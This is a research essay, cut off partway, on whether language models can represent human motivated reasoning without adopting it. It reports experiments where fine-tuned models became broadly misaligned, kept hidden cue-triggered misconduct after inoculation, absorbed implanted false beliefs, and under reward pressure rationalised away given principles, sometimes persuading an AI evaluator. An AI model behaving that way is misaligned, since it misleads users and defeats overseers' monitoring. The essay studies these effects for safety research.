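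The two accounts have different implications for a predictor that lacks the bias it is predicting. If the predictor works from theory, it can use the fact that the coffee drinker halves the weight of unwelcome reports to calculate 75%, without discounting any reports itself. If it works only by simulation, it pretends to want coffee to be harmless and then weighs the four reports. But wishes do not affect how it weighs evidence, so it predicts 50%. The chess engine Leela was in a similar position, and it predicted the weakest players worst.

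People share many biases and still fail to predict them, so sharing a bias does not guarantee that a system can predict it. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols used this failure in *Folk Psychology: Simulation or Tacit Theory?* (1992) to argue against simulation, the view that people predict others by running their own reasoning. If so, they argued, the predictions should include the quirks of that reasoning, because the same machinery would produce both. A theory can leave a quirk out, so people's surprise at how others behave suggests that they were relying on a theory.

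One of their examples came from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had office workers buy one-dollar lottery tickets. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, workers who had picked their own asked for nearly nine dollars on average, while those who had been handed a ticket asked for about two. Most people who hear about the experiment do not expect such a large difference.

Defenders of simulation replied that someone who only reads about the lottery may fail to imagine whatever makes a ticket seem more valuable to the person who chose it, so she uses the right mental process but gives it the wrong inputs. Later experimenters also had trouble reproducing Langer's effect, which makes it an unreliable example. Goldman, Stich and Nichols all came to accept that people use both theory and simulation.

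The reply about inputs applies to motivated reasoning too. A forecaster who doesn't care about coffee can easily suppose that she wants it to be harmless, but supposing this may not make an unfavourable report feel like bad news. If it doesn't, a person can be prone to motivated reasoning and still mispredict it in others. Giving a system the bias then wouldn't guarantee that it could predict how the coffee drinker would reason, and on the theory account it wouldn't need the bias to do so.

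Neither account fully describes language models. When a model writes the coffee drinker's monologue, it may draw on general knowledge about people like her, or it may carry out something close to her biased reasoning one sentence at a time. Either process could produce the same text, so keeping her reasoning separate from the model's own matters more when the model simulates her than when it only forecasts a number.

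### How pretence leaks

Simulation works only if people keep the pretend beliefs separate from their own, which they do imperfectly. Their own knowledge can affect the pretence, as when a simulated pupil solves a problem that the pupil should get wrong. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, cites research suggesting that people interpret others' thinking by comparing it with their own, and that holding back their own perspective takes effort.

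Pretence can also affect belief. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Harris and colleagues, young children pretended that an empty box contained a monster. They knew they were pretending, but some were uneasy when the experimenter was about to leave them alone with the box. Taking on a role can shift adults' opinions too. In Little and Nunnari's second experiment, people moved towards the side they had to argue for, even when they learned their side only after reading the information.

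These results are about people, and a language model could be better or worse at keeping a role separate. It might be better because a developer can delete the conversation and start again with the same model, so that nothing from the role remains. Within one long conversation, though, the coffee drinker's monologue stays in the text the model uses to predict its next words, and the model has to keep applying the label "she thinks" even if it appears only once, at the top.

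### Whether language models keep beliefs apart

Psychologists usually test whether someone can represent another person's false belief with a false-belief task. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) explains that participants in this task predict what a character will do when the character's belief differs from what the participants know. For example, a character puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and then someone moves them to a shelf. To predict that she will look in the drawer, a participant has to use her belief about where the keys are, not their real location.

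A right answer from a language model doesn't show how the model reached it, because such stories are common in its training text. Researchers can look inside the model with a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information from the model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers that represents this activity at some point in the text, a linear probe calculates

score = w · h + b

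where researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples. One probe might learn to tell whether the keys are in the drawer, and another whether the character believes they are. If both still work on stories where the answers differ, the model's activity contains both pieces of information.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* argues that models have such separate representations. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism in which a model looks back to earlier parts of a story for information about a character's belief. A successful probe does not establish that the model uses what the probe finds. A stronger test is to alter the activity that the probe reads and check that the model's answer about the character changes while its answer about the keys stays the same.

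Tests of what models say have given mixed results. Street and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that the best models could follow several layers of belief, such as what one person thinks another person wants. Ullman (2023) had found that small changes to standard stories could make a model fail. In one altered story, a transparent bag of popcorn was labelled "chocolate", and the model still answered that the character believed it contained chocolate. The model had apparently learned that characters in such stories are mistaken, and did not account for this one being able to see the popcorn.

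A model that predicts false beliefs where there are none could also wrongly predict bias. If most coffee drinkers in its examples explain away bad news, it may predict that a particular coffee drinker will too, even after she has said the unfavourable reports changed her mind.

The test closest to the separation argument asks models directly about false beliefs. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models thousands of questions about what people believe or know. Newer models were right about 95% of the time when a third person held the false belief, but only about 63% of the time when the user stated the false belief as her own and asked whether she held it. The correct answer is yes, since she has just said so. A model that replies that the claim is false hasn't answered whether she believes it.

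The gap suggests that models can represent a false belief but do so less reliably when the user holds it. Post-training may contribute, because it teaches assistants to correct users' mistakes. A correction is often welcome, but the model should first acknowledge what the user believes. If the coffee drinker asks for a fair summary of her own position, the model should summarize it fairly, then add the reasons to doubt it if necessary.

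Most of these tests use characters who are mistaken because they missed an event or because someone told them something false. These tests show little about whether models can represent a belief that someone holds because she wants it to be true.

### Using a claim and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish *using* a sentence to say something from *mentioning* it to talk about it. A doctor who tells a patient "Coffee is harmless" uses the sentence, while one who writes "The patient's claim that coffee is harmless goes beyond the evidence" mentions it and asserts something else. Both statements contain the words "coffee is harmless", so a system that processes only the words will confuse use with mention.

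Gligorić and colleagues (2024) found in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that language models meant to detect misinformation and hate speech also flagged posts that quoted such material to refute it. Prompts that explained the difference between using a statement and mentioning it reduced these errors but did not remove them.

A model that confused use with mention could treat a quotation as an endorsement. A developer who filtered every slanted argument out of the training text would make the same mistake, and would lose the pages that quote such arguments to explain what is wrong with them.

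The distinction between representing a belief and holding it is harder to apply to motivated reasoning, because much of that reasoning lies in what a writer leaves out. Quotation marks can show that a complaint about a study came from a coffee drinker, but not which studies she did not criticize. A report that attributes each argument to her may still mislead readers if it omits the same evidence she did.

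### Developers' rules on assertion

Two large developers have published rules on when a model may say something it does not believe. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Its honesty rules forbid even white lies, such as praising a gift one dislikes, but they apply only to *sincere assertions*, which are first-person claims that something is true. A *performative assertion* is one that both sides know is not a direct expression of the speaker's views. Claude may therefore play a role, list counterarguments or write a persuasive essay on request without being dishonest, and it may add a note that the essay does not reflect its considered view.

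Claude may also answer within a framework when the context makes clear that it is doing so. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, and the user can still ask about that. By the same rule, Claude could explain how the coffee drinker would answer a critic without saying each time whether she was right. Anthropic's rules on avoiding harm still apply to such answers, so Claude needs to take more care with a subject like alternative medicine.

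Anthropic tells Claude that its sincere assertions, besides being true, should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, or express more confidence than it has. Motivated reasoning usually relies on these methods. A monologue in the coffee drinker's voice may use all of them, but a health summary in Claude's own voice may not, even if every sentence is accurate.

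OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company announced the current version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. One of its five core values is honesty and transparency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask the model to adopt a perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

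In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a US Supreme Court decision. The model should give the arguments of supporters and critics, not slant its answer towards the Democrats. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, agrees with the answer but complains that many of the new examples are so easy that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

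A system can also predict the effect of a false claim without asserting it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means. Customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify. The model can predict that a story about a death in the family would probably work, but it must not invent one. It has to tell the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay the fee.

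The Spec also limits how a model may use a prediction about its own user. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI notes that a user might later regret sending an angry email, and allows the model to mention this. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) asked the model to affirm a user's feelings without affirming an ungrounded belief that might cause distress. If a user said that television newscasters could read his thoughts, the model could acknowledge that he had noticed a strong link and ask about times when there was none. Saying that the newscasters really did seem to pick up his thoughts broke the rule, because the model would then be asserting the belief instead of attributing it to him, as the acceptable reply did. OpenAI's August 2026 update, according to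 its *Model Release Notes*, also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

Both companies' rules are clear when someone openly asks for a one-sided case. They are harder to apply when the coffee drinker asks, "What's wrong with the two studies that found harm?" She may want a list of objections, which the model can supply as a performance, or an honest assessment of the studies. A motivated reasoner is especially likely to ask for the list and treat it as an assessment, because on Kunda's account she wants a case that would persuade a neutral observer. The answer then fails Anthropic's test for a performative assertion, which requires both sides to understand that the answer is one-sided. If the same objections apply to the two favourable studies, the model could avoid this problem by saying so.

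These documents describe what the companies want and are not evidence of how their models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution.

### The case for AI that reasons like its users

In a position paper presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Keswani and colleagues argue that in many settings, especially when the stakes are high, people need AI systems that reason as they do and explain that reasoning accurately. They call this cognitive alignment. A doctor who has to delegate decisions about who receives a kidney may reasonably prefer a system that considers the same factors she would, for the same reasons. She can then predict where it may fail, and it acts for what she regards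 as the right ethical reasons.

In a survey, 150 people in the United States compared three imaginary AI systems that were equally accurate. One could not explain how it reached its decisions. Another explained them accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way. The third explained them accurately and reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. About 87% could imagine a situation where they would prefer the human-like system. A statistically significant majority chose it for five of 16 specific uses, including moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. For tasks such as predicting the weather, many had no preference.

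People may be unable to check a method they do not understand, and a system that acts for someone arguably ought to act on her reasons. Both points challenge the idea that a system should model human reasoning but always use its own. Keswani and colleagues also point out that reasoning differently is not always an error. Military medics were willing to hand decisions to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range.

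The argument doesn't extend to people's errors, and Keswani and colleagues don't claim that it does. The systems in their survey were equally accurate, but a system that copied the coffee drinker's reasoning would be less accurate than one that read the reports fairly. A thoughtful, informed person also reasons better than an average person on a bad day. When participants considered kidney allocation and self-driving cars in more detail, over half rated correcting systematic errors or biases as essential or very desirable.

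Keswani and colleagues discuss a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but strongly favours graduates of elite universities. They want the system's model of its users to reflect "reasoning they endorse, not just patterns they exhibit". The system could show her the conflict, ask why she thinks it exists, and let her decide whether to change the model or her decision. It therefore has to represent both how she chooses and how she wants to choose, which requires modelling her errors without adopting them.

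Motivated reasoning makes this remedy harder to apply because the person usually endorses each step of their reasoning. If a system asked the coffee drinker to approve its description of her reasoning, she would probably accept "gives less weight to small studies" and reject "gives less weight to unwelcome studies". The system would then have to show her two equally small studies that she had treated differently.

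She may still have a good reason for the difference, or may say she prefers to keep her belief. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence about how best to resolve such conflicts. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the system cannot tell from her behaviour alone which parts of her reasoning are mistakes and which reflect her values.

A system that copies a user's reasoning is also less useful for checking it. Suppose the coffee drinker wrongly dismisses a report and a system checks her work. If the system discounts the same reports for the same reasons, it will probably miss the mistake too, and its agreement will make her more confident. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which AI systems that worked differently from people caught errors that people had missed, though they also cite evidence to the contrary.

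### Knowing a concept and being motivated by it

A developer might accept that a model can represent a bias without holding it and still worry that the knowledge will affect what the model does. Carlsmith discusses a related distinction in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, where he responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that current training methods will produce AI systems with strange, inhuman motives. He argues that models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early in training. He grants that a model can know what these concepts mean without being motivated by them, like a genie that understands a wish perfectly but does not care about it.

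By the same distinction, a model can represent exactly how the coffee drinker protects her conclusion without having a conclusion of its own to protect. Knowing how people talk themselves into bad investments gives a fraud investigator no reason to make one.

But Carlsmith also argues that having these human-like concepts so early makes them more likely to shape a model's motives. He sees this as a reason for some optimism, since developers want models to care about honesty. If he is right, though, a model that has learned in detail how people defend what they want to believe may also be more likely to do it than a model that has never encountered the idea. Carlsmith does not discuss this case. One important difference is that developers deliberately reward honesty after a model has learned what it is, but usually reward motivated reasoning only by accident.

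## How training on false reasoning can change a model's own conduct

To teach a model how the coffee drinker reasons, a developer would probably train it on many pages of reasoning like hers. The model might learn only to predict and imitate her, or it might also come to believe that coffee is harmless, start discounting unwelcome evidence itself, or behave worse on unrelated subjects. Nobody seems to have trained a model on examples of motivated reasoning and checked for these effects. The closest experiments trained models on insecure code, wrong answers to ordinary questions, and invented facts. Another experiment produced something like motivated reasoning without any human examples of it.

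### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad bad conduct that appears after a model learns from narrow faulty data.

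Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. The first contained secure code, and the second kept the insecure code but had users ask for it openly and give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither set produced broad misconduct in their tests, so insecure code alone could not explain the misconduct. They suggested that a stated purpose helps because it explains the assistant's answer without any bad intention.

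This is encouraging for a developer who wants to model the coffee drinker, because an example that begins with a request to write what she would say also gives the model an innocent explanation for a slanted text. But Dubiński and colleagues found that training on the same educational examples can still produce misaligned answers. Their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave almost none when asked the standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers placed those questions in a classroom setting like the one in the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both settings. GPT-4o, an older model, barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

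### Harmless errors that a model can see through

Most motivated reasoning looks harmless, unlike insecure code, which can hurt someone. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless errors in school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports can also cause emergent misalignment.

For each subject, the researchers instructed a model to answer questions incorrectly, then had it rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. A second model rated all the answers from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and the researchers divided them into five levels. In one example, the question is where to go to see the Eiffel Tower. The first-level answer is Madrid, the third-level answer is London, and the fifth-level answer is that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

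Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then fine-tuned the model Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level of error in each subject, and on correct answers for comparison. They removed the instructions that had asked for errors, so the model saw only questions and answers. It gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated test questions after training on the mildest mathematics errors, and to more than 60% after training on the worst. Worse errors also led to more misaligned answers in the other subjects. The models' scores on tests of general ability fell little, so the misaligned answers were not simply a result of lost ability.

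The researchers had suspected that the rise depended on how strongly the model disbelieved the answers it learned to give. They measured belief in two ways:

- The model answered multiple-choice questions with six options, one true and one from each level of wrongness. The researchers read off the probability it gave to each letter, then moved the options around and averaged the results so that a preference for, say, the letter A would not count as a belief.
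- A linear probe, like those used to study false-belief stories, scored how true each statement appeared to be from the model's internal activity.

Before fine-tuning, the more absurd answers scored as less true on both measures. Across the four subjects, the less true a training set's answers scored in the original model, the more misaligned the model became after learning them. The correlation was above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions and above 0.7 on a second set of questions.

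After fine-tuning, the measures no longer agreed. The model answered open questions with answers as wrong as those in its training data, but in the multiple-choice test it still gave more probability to the true answer. The probe became less able to distinguish wrong answers from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement *internal inconsistency*. Both the inconsistency and the misconduct increased with the wrongness of the training data, and they think the inconsistency is the likely cause of the misconduct. They also measured eight character traits from the models' internal activity. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism increased most, which is plausible for a model that has learned to write answers it rates as less probable than the truth.

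The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a correlation, and the more strongly disbelieved answers also differ in who would give them. Someone might honestly think the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, but only someone joking or lying would say it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. The model may therefore have learned what kind of speaker gives such answers and begun to behave like that speaker in general. Dubiński and colleagues describe a similar interpretation of emergent misalignment, in which the training changes the character the assistant plays. Either process would produce the same rise from level to level.

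On both accounts, the danger of training on motivated reasoning would vary from case to case. The coffee drinker's conclusion is too confident but not absurd, and a sensible person might share each of her doubts about the unfavourable reports, so her reasoning would probably belong with the mildest errors. A heavy smoker's case that cigarettes are harmless would be a more serious error, because a model has strong evidence against it. Even the mildest mathematics errors had some effect, though. These experiments also used errors that were produced deliberately, whereas a motivated reasoner usually believes what she says.

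### One false fact taught in two ways

Few developers would train a model on absurd answers, but many update models with individual facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore chose 12 facts the model already held firmly, such as the United Kingdom's vote to leave the European Union, and trained it to assert the opposite of each.

The researchers produced the training answers in two ways. For the *instructed-false* version, they told a model to answer questions on the subject incorrectly, based on the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. For the *immersive-false* version, they described a world in which the claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew all this to be true. Both versions covered the same kinds of question at similar length. They again deleted the instructions and trained only on the questions and answers.

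To find out how much of the true belief remained afterwards, they compared the probe's scores for true and false statements about each fact:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated statements

Suppose, for illustration, that true statements score 2 on average, false ones score 0.5, and the scores for unrelated statements have a standard deviation of 1.5. The surviving belief is then (2 − 0.5)/1.5 = 1, so the model still ranks the truth above the falsehood. If training swaps the two averages, the surviving belief becomes −1, which reverses the ranking.

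The models trained on the instructed-false version all asserted the falsehood, but how much of the true belief they kept varied by fact, and those that kept more misbehaved more. On Betley and colleagues' questions, the correlation was 0.96, excluding one fact about Pluto that did not fit the pattern. The immersive-false version produced less misconduct on 11 of the 12 facts, whichever set of test questions was used, though for a few facts the difference was very small. On the twelfth, about mitochondria, the two versions tied on one set of questions.

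Most models trained on the immersive version ended with a surviving belief below zero, which supports the idea that a model behaves worse when it asserts what it still disbelieves. But the immersive models also showed less misconduct than other models with the same surviving belief, so something else about the answers also mattered.

A developer could not have identified the riskier version by screening the data for harm. Two automatic filters flagged at most about 2% of the answers in either version, though they caught at least three quarters of a set of openly bad medical and financial advice. The trait measurements showed that both versions contained falsehoods but did not predict which would cause more misconduct.

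Neither version gives developers what they need to model the coffee drinker, because both train the model to assert the falsehood in its own voice. The instructed-false version damages conduct more, though it tends to leave the model's true belief intact. The immersive-false version does less damage, but largely because the model comes to believe the falsehood. If internal inconsistency causes the misconduct, training the model to attribute the belief to the coffee drinker should avoid it, because the model would not have to assert anything it disbelieves, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test this.

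### How deep an implanted belief can go

Some researchers implant false beliefs in models on purpose, for example to see how a model behaves when it does not know it is being tested. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they have one language model write thousands of news articles, textbook pages and other documents that all assume the same false claim, then train another model on them.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model trained this way believes the claim or only repeats it. One of their 24 claims was that cooks usually bake cakes at 450°F, though the normal temperature is about 350°F. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents that supported a claim, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then gave it tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance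 costs. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

The trained models generally used the false claims in such tasks and defended them in argument. They held on to most of them even when the researchers told them that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. Models given the claims only in a prompt often used them too, but tended to give them up under pressure.

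Belief was weakest for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. One model was taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. It used the cube in physics problems but could identify the claim as an error when asked to criticise a passage. Its belief depended on how the researchers asked, much like that of the models that asserted wrong answers but preferred the true ones in a multiple-choice test. Slocum and colleagues studied belief, not misconduct, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not train on documents of this kind, so it is unknown whether a partly implanted belief also makes a model behave badly.

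These results suggest that training on motivated reasoning carries a different risk from emergent misalignment. The coffee drinker's conclusion is plausible, and many coffee drinkers may defend it with different arguments. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents implanted a claim more effectively than paraphrases of a single text. A large collection of one-sided writing could therefore implant the claim that coffee is harmless without otherwise changing the model's conduct. Ordinary training text would offset some of this effect because it also contains the other side.

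### Text that carries a warning

Labelling false claims as false in the training text often fails to stop a model from learning them as true. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on documents that repeatedly warned that a claim was false still came to treat it as true. The researchers call this effect *negation neglect*, and it appeared in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Labelling the claim as fiction did not prevent it either.

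*LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the research, describes models trained on documents that presented the singer Ed Sheeran as a champion sprinter and warned that this was untrue. The models still predicted that he would easily beat an amateur runner. The belief also persisted when the documents came from an unreliable source, such as a discredited conspiracy website. Naming the athlete who had really won the race worked better than a warning, but with corrections like this, models still expressed the false belief 39.9% of the time, on average across six claims.

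Mayne and colleagues report that training a model on conversations flagged as malicious can also lead it to behave in the same way. A developer who trained a model on examples of motivated reasoning labelled "mistakes to avoid" might therefore teach it to make those mistakes. Mayne and colleagues think that training favours solutions in which the model treats a claim as true. A model can learn a claim and its negation together, but that solution tends not to last if training continues.

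These results seem at odds with how language models usually behave. A model can learn from text that some people believe the Earth is flat without coming to believe it. This may be because its original training also included a great deal of text that treats the Earth as round, while a fine-tuning set about an invented sprinter contains mostly the claim and the warning. If so, such warnings would be least reliable when a model has little other information on the subject. This would matter for motivated reasoning about new or obscure questions, where one side may have written most of the available text.

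An informal experiment suggests that attributing a claim to someone might reduce a model's belief in it more than calling it false. In *gabeorosan's Shortform*, a forum user reports that merely stating that a document was false had little effect on a model's belief in it. The belief fell significantly when the added text attributed the document to a known author of fiction or had a credible expert deny the claim. The user suggests that models handle these framings better because they resemble text the models have already seen. The post is brief, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. The experiment also concerns who wrote a document, whereas a developer modelling the coffee drinker needs to attribute a belief to a person.

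Training can also weaken a model's existing habit of saying where a claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, placed false facts in a marked part of the prompt. Before the researchers trained it, Qwen3-8B almost always named the source of such a fact when it went along with it. They then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact, and was written as though the fact were true.

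Sutradhar and Roger tested the model on facts it had not seen in training and counted how often it relied on the fact in the prompt without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. They wanted this result because they were looking for an efficient way to make models believe things during safety tests. But it is a warning for developers who want a model to keep attributing beliefs to the people who hold them, as in "she thinks". Training on documents that take their claims for granted can teach a model to repeat claims from a prompt as its own knowledge, even claims that never appeared in training.

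Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for leaving out the source, which made it name the source even less often. A developer could presumably teach the model to say whose belief it is reporting by rewarding it for doing so.

### Explaining the bad output during training

Another method, *inoculation prompting*, pairs each training example with an instruction that calls for the bad output or accounts for it. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction already explains the examples, the model can learn to produce them without changing how it behaves when the instruction is absent. The educational requests for insecure code worked similarly, although their wording varied between examples.

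In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Once the instruction was removed, the models very rarely showed emergent misalignment. But they had still learned the bad behaviour, and telling them that they were evil brought it out fairly easily. Telling them that they wrote insecure code also brought it out to some extent.

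Dubiński and colleagues found that much more innocent instructions could have the same effect. Models trained in this way also gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". This prompt did not have that effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. In another experiment, the training data included 90 harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those answers. Training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing largely removed this behaviour in nine of ten models. When the researchers put the instruction back, those nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which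 suggests that they were responding to the instruction's wording rather than its meaning.

Other common remedies left the same kind of hidden problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard test questions. But when asked to put its answers in a template like those used for Python code, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, and still 22.3% of the time when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. Training on helpful answers after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the template fell to 0.41%, still several times higher than without it.

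These remedies reduce misconduct, and ordinary users may seldom meet the conditions that bring it back. For a model trained on motivated reasoning, though, those conditions could be common. Suppose a developer trains a model on slanted monologues, each introduced by a note that the speaker wants a certain answer to be true. That wish would then be the cue for slanted reasoning. When the coffee drinker tells the model how much she hopes coffee is harmless, it may start to reason as she does, in its own voice. No experiment has tested this, but it follows the pattern that Dubiński and colleagues found. Mixing in correct examples protected small models' algebra when they learned student misconceptions, but here it might hide the problem from tests that don't include the cue.

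One change to the training that reduced the problem was to use answers the model had written itself. Dubiński and colleagues told models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to be truthful about everything else, and kept this instruction in the training examples. When they repeated the instruction at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers when the test instruction was only similar to the original or had the opposite meaning. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way.

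The second was to include written reasoning leading up to each wrong answer in the training examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 18.4% of the time under the original instruction when it learned from wrong answers alone, and 3.1% of the time when the reasoning was included. Dubiński and colleagues think this works because the reasoning gives an innocent explanation, for instance that the user wants an incorrect answer. When they removed the reasoning but kept the markers around it, the rate was 6.3%, so some of the improvement came from something other than the reasoning.

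Inoculation may also work better in companies' own training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun using it to train its Claude models. The models in the Anthropic study learned by reinforcement from their own answers and reasoned throughout, which may partly explain the difference. But the researchers tested them without the training instruction, so the figures do not show what would happen if a similar instruction appeared.

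### Motivated reasoning that comes from rewards

A developer who finds these risks too great might remove every example of motivated reasoning from the training data, but the model may still learn to produce it if the developer's rewards favour particular conclusions.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, showed how this can happen with reinforcement learning on Llama 3 8B, a small model. The model reasoned in writing before it answered. In four of the five settings, it chose between two options, and the researchers rewarded one kind of choice whatever reasons the model gave. Two of these settings offered a safe choice and a risky one, and the other two offered a smaller benefit now and a larger one later. In the fifth setting, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests.

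The researchers then gave each model a short list of principles that conflicted with what it had learned. A model rewarded for safe choices, for example, received the principle that it should recommend the option with the highest potential reward, regardless of risk. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and less, but they seldom dismissed them openly. The model trained to be safe argued that a guaranteed benefit was the highest potential reward and that the principle therefore supported the safe option. A model trained to take risks, given principles that favoured safety, called the risk manageable and took it.

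This resembles Kunda's account of people who build a case that looks objective and reinterpret real rules to suit the conclusion they want. Here rewards, rather than a wish, favour a particular answer regardless of what the principles support. But the comparison is limited because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The models may have chosen first and added the reasons afterwards, in which case the bias would affect their explanations more than their decisions.

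The main test also encouraged rationalisation. In the four settings with two options, the prompt asked the model what it wanted to do, and then asked it to explain how its choice fulfilled any principle it seemed to break. Howe and Carroll repeated the test with a stricter prompt that asked only for careful application of the principles. The models complied more often, but in most settings their compliance still fell during training. The models were also small and learned from fewer than 250 examples per setting, all of which favoured the same behaviour. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading company would train a model entirely on data that conflicts with its later instructions, and they leave open what a small share of such data would do.

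The experiment doesn't show that a model would invent motivated reasoning if it had never encountered any. Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, and probably drew on it to produce excuses. But the rewarded examples were the model's own answers, so the developer could have removed every human rationalisation from this stage of training without changing the result. The pressure came from rewarding one conclusion while asking for reasons. A developer who wants to prevent motivated reasoning therefore has to examine the rewards as well as the training text.

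Someone also has to notice motivated reasoning when it appears. Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate how genuine each piece of reasoning was, and it gave lower ratings as compliance fell. Gemini was hard to calibrate. With an earlier prompt it missed about 20% of the motivated reasoning, and with the final one it seems to have flagged a good deal of honest reasoning as motivated.

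In a small number of cases, the motivated reasoning persuaded the evaluator. One model was given a principle that favoured long-term value and had to choose between a good sword now and a far better one in a year. It chose the first, arguing that it might not need a sword in a year, and the evaluator accepted this as a reasonable reading of the principle. When the evaluator saw only the answers in such cases, it correctly marked them as wrong. This is an argument for teaching at least some systems about motivated reasoning. A developer who removed it from all training text could end up with one model that rationalises because of its rewards and another that is poor at recognising this.

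### Which training formats the evidence favours

The evidence is most clearly against training a model to assert, without explanation, a conclusion it has good reason to disbelieve. If a developer uses biased reasoning, each example should state why the text is biased, for instance because the user asked how a particular person would argue. Including written reasoning that repeats this explanation seems to help further. Training on text the model wrote itself also seems to help some models. A heading that marks the passage as wrong offers little protection. If the claim is false, a specific correction is better than a warning, although models may still absorb the claim.

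Accurate descriptions of the coffee drinker's reasoning are probably safer than monologues in her voice. But they may not teach a model to reproduce her arguments, and because of negation neglect, the model may not retain the fact that the belief was hers.

In the missing experiment, researchers would train models on the same piece of motivated reasoning in different forms. One model would be trained on the coffee drinker's monologue as the assistant's own answer, another on the same words quoted from her, and a third on the quotation followed by a fair reading of the reports. A control model would be trained on fair reasoning of similar length. Researchers could then ask each model how likely it is that coffee is harmless, what the coffee drinker would say, and the standard questions about unrelated misconduct. They would need to repeat these questions with cues from the training examples,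 such as a user who hopes for a particular answer.

Some of the examples should also reach true conclusions. These examples would pass any filter for false claims. If a model trained on them began to discount evidence against its own answers on other subjects, it would have learned biased reasoning without learning a falsehood. Experiments based on wrong answers and invented facts cannot detect this, because every biased answer in their data is also false.

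## What happens when AI systems learn from judges who reason with a motive

Howe and Carroll deliberately rewarded a model for reaching one conclusion, and it learned to argue for that conclusion regardless of its principles. Developers can create the same pressure by accident when they train a model on people's ratings. A rater like the coffee drinker will tend to approve of answers that call coffee harmless, so a model trained to earn her approval will tend to give those answers.

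### How raters' preferences reach the assistant

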